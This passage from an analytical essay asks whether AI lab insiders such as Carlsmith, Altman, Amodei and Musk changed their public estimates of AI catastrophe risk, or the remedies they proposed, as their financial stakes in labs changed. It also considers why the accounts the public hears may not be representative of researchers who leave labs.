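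Carlsmith also worried that too many safety researchers were gathering at one company and that his colleagues or his shares might influence him. He negotiated the right to publish without approval, except on his own work at Anthropic, and planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take equity at all, when his assessment of Claude might imply that training or deployment should stop. Carlsmith could still want the money, even though his precautions make him less dependent on it.

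Another reader thought the post fully justified refusing the job, and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify taking it. A third replied that Carlsmith just weighed the arguments differently. Both interpretations fit the text, since someone can sincerely believe that no company should build superintelligence and also that good people should work at the companies trying to build it.

Carlsmith wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* after he joined, and in it he still wants humanity to be able to slow AI down if safety requires it. He also challenges the belief that a lab or country with rivals has no choice but to race. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a competitor does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Racing makes sense if the competitor is racing. If the competitor holds back, racing raises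 the risk from 10 percent to 50, so you may well prefer to hold back too, even without a treaty.

Carlsmith warns in the essay that restraint could concentrate power, and that it might sometimes do more harm than good even while a serious risk remains. A lab would welcome this more than an unconditional demand to stop. But he had already raised the problem of concentrated power in 2025, before he started work, so his warning about it here is poor evidence that the job changed him.

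### Building one

Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity. A few weeks later, he called on governments to regulate its development. In January 2023 he still described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". About a week before Coxon resigned, Altman warned G20 officials that things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted fast, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. That danger is much narrower than extinction, and the officials he warned could do something about it.

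Altman's 2015 post ranked the threat from AI but gave no probability to compare with what he says now. Changes in the policies he supports are easier to trace. He favoured regulation before he had an AI company, asked for licences while OpenAI was ahead, and by 2025 had turned against requiring approval before release. After the attack on Hugging Face, he supported a joint slowdown. The first three positions fit what he stood to gain at the time fairly well. The last also fits the evidence from his own company's failures.

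In October 2023 Dario Amodei told a podcast interviewer that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he gave a figure of 25 percent, reported in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job*. That was the top of his earlier range, although Anthropic's value had grown many times over in between. Neither estimate was limited to extinction, and he worded them differently, so they are good evidence only that his odds did not fall sharply.

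Amodei's tone has become more urgent. He told Big Technology in 2025 that he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI grew more powerful, but he was talking about how fast AI was improving, a claim that also helps to sell it. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage Lockwood quotes, called legislation the only solution to a commercial race that was making it harder to focus on keeping AI under control. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that the essay narrowed the options under discussion and attacked people who spoke too plainly. By September Amodei was asking for a slower pace, though mostly on the condition that other labs slowed too.

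Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He registered xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before the release of an open letter, which he signed, calling for labs to pause. When he presented the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic, so xAI would try to build it well. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent, and added that the likely benefits outweighed the danger.

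Musk's proposed remedy therefore shifted in favour of his new interest, though he still described the danger as serious. Since then he has sometimes supported restraint. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, which most of his competitors fought, and in 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, as News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) notes. Both positions could have restricted xAI, but a company that is behind can also gain when the leaders slow down.

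### How far the cases generalise

Only Amodei and Carlsmith estimated AI risk both before and after their stakes in a lab grew, in terms similar enough to roughly compare, and neither lowered his estimate. Carlsmith's case is weaker evidence because he published his later estimate before his first day at Anthropic. The two cases count against the idea that lab money quickly makes people deny the danger, but they don't rule out a smaller effect, since both men might have given higher odds without the shares.

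When people's stakes changed, the remedies they proposed changed more than their estimates of the risk, but the clearest examples are Altman and Musk. Karnofsky and Carlsmith kept much the same remedies after joining Anthropic. The idea that people speak more bluntly after leaving a lab rests on Hinton and Coxon. Coxon gave some support for it in his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, though outsiders can't check what was said in private.

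Comparing a person's views before and after their stakes changed rules out lasting differences in temperament and background as an explanation, but not changes in AI. Hinton's views shifted in the months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Altman, Amodei and Coxon all sounded more alarmed in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, although Coxon was giving up shares while Amodei was preparing to list his company. Because those two had stakes moving in opposite directions, a shared cause is more likely than their separate finances. The attack is an obvious candidate, but the public had also become more willing to listen to warnings, which could have encouraged all three.

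Another problem is that the cases the public hears about may not be representative. Researchers who leave a lab for a better-paid job seldom write publicly about extinction risk if their opinion of it hasn't changed. Suppose 400 researchers leave labs in a year, 40 of them more worried than when they arrived, 40 less worried and 320 unchanged. If half of the more worried explain themselves in public but only one in twenty of the less worried do, the public will hear 20 alarming accounts and two reassuring ones. Working in a lab would seem to make people more afraid, even though equal numbers had become more and less worried.

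Carlsmith's post is unusually useful because he wrote down his views before anyone knew how working at Anthropic would affect him, though he had already accepted the offer and shown the text to the company's communications staff. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, and that the company might one day need to drop out of the AI race alone. He refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', which was reasonable, since he might learn something from them. If he does abandon either position, readers can compare his new reasons with the old ones and judge whether new evidence accounts for the change.
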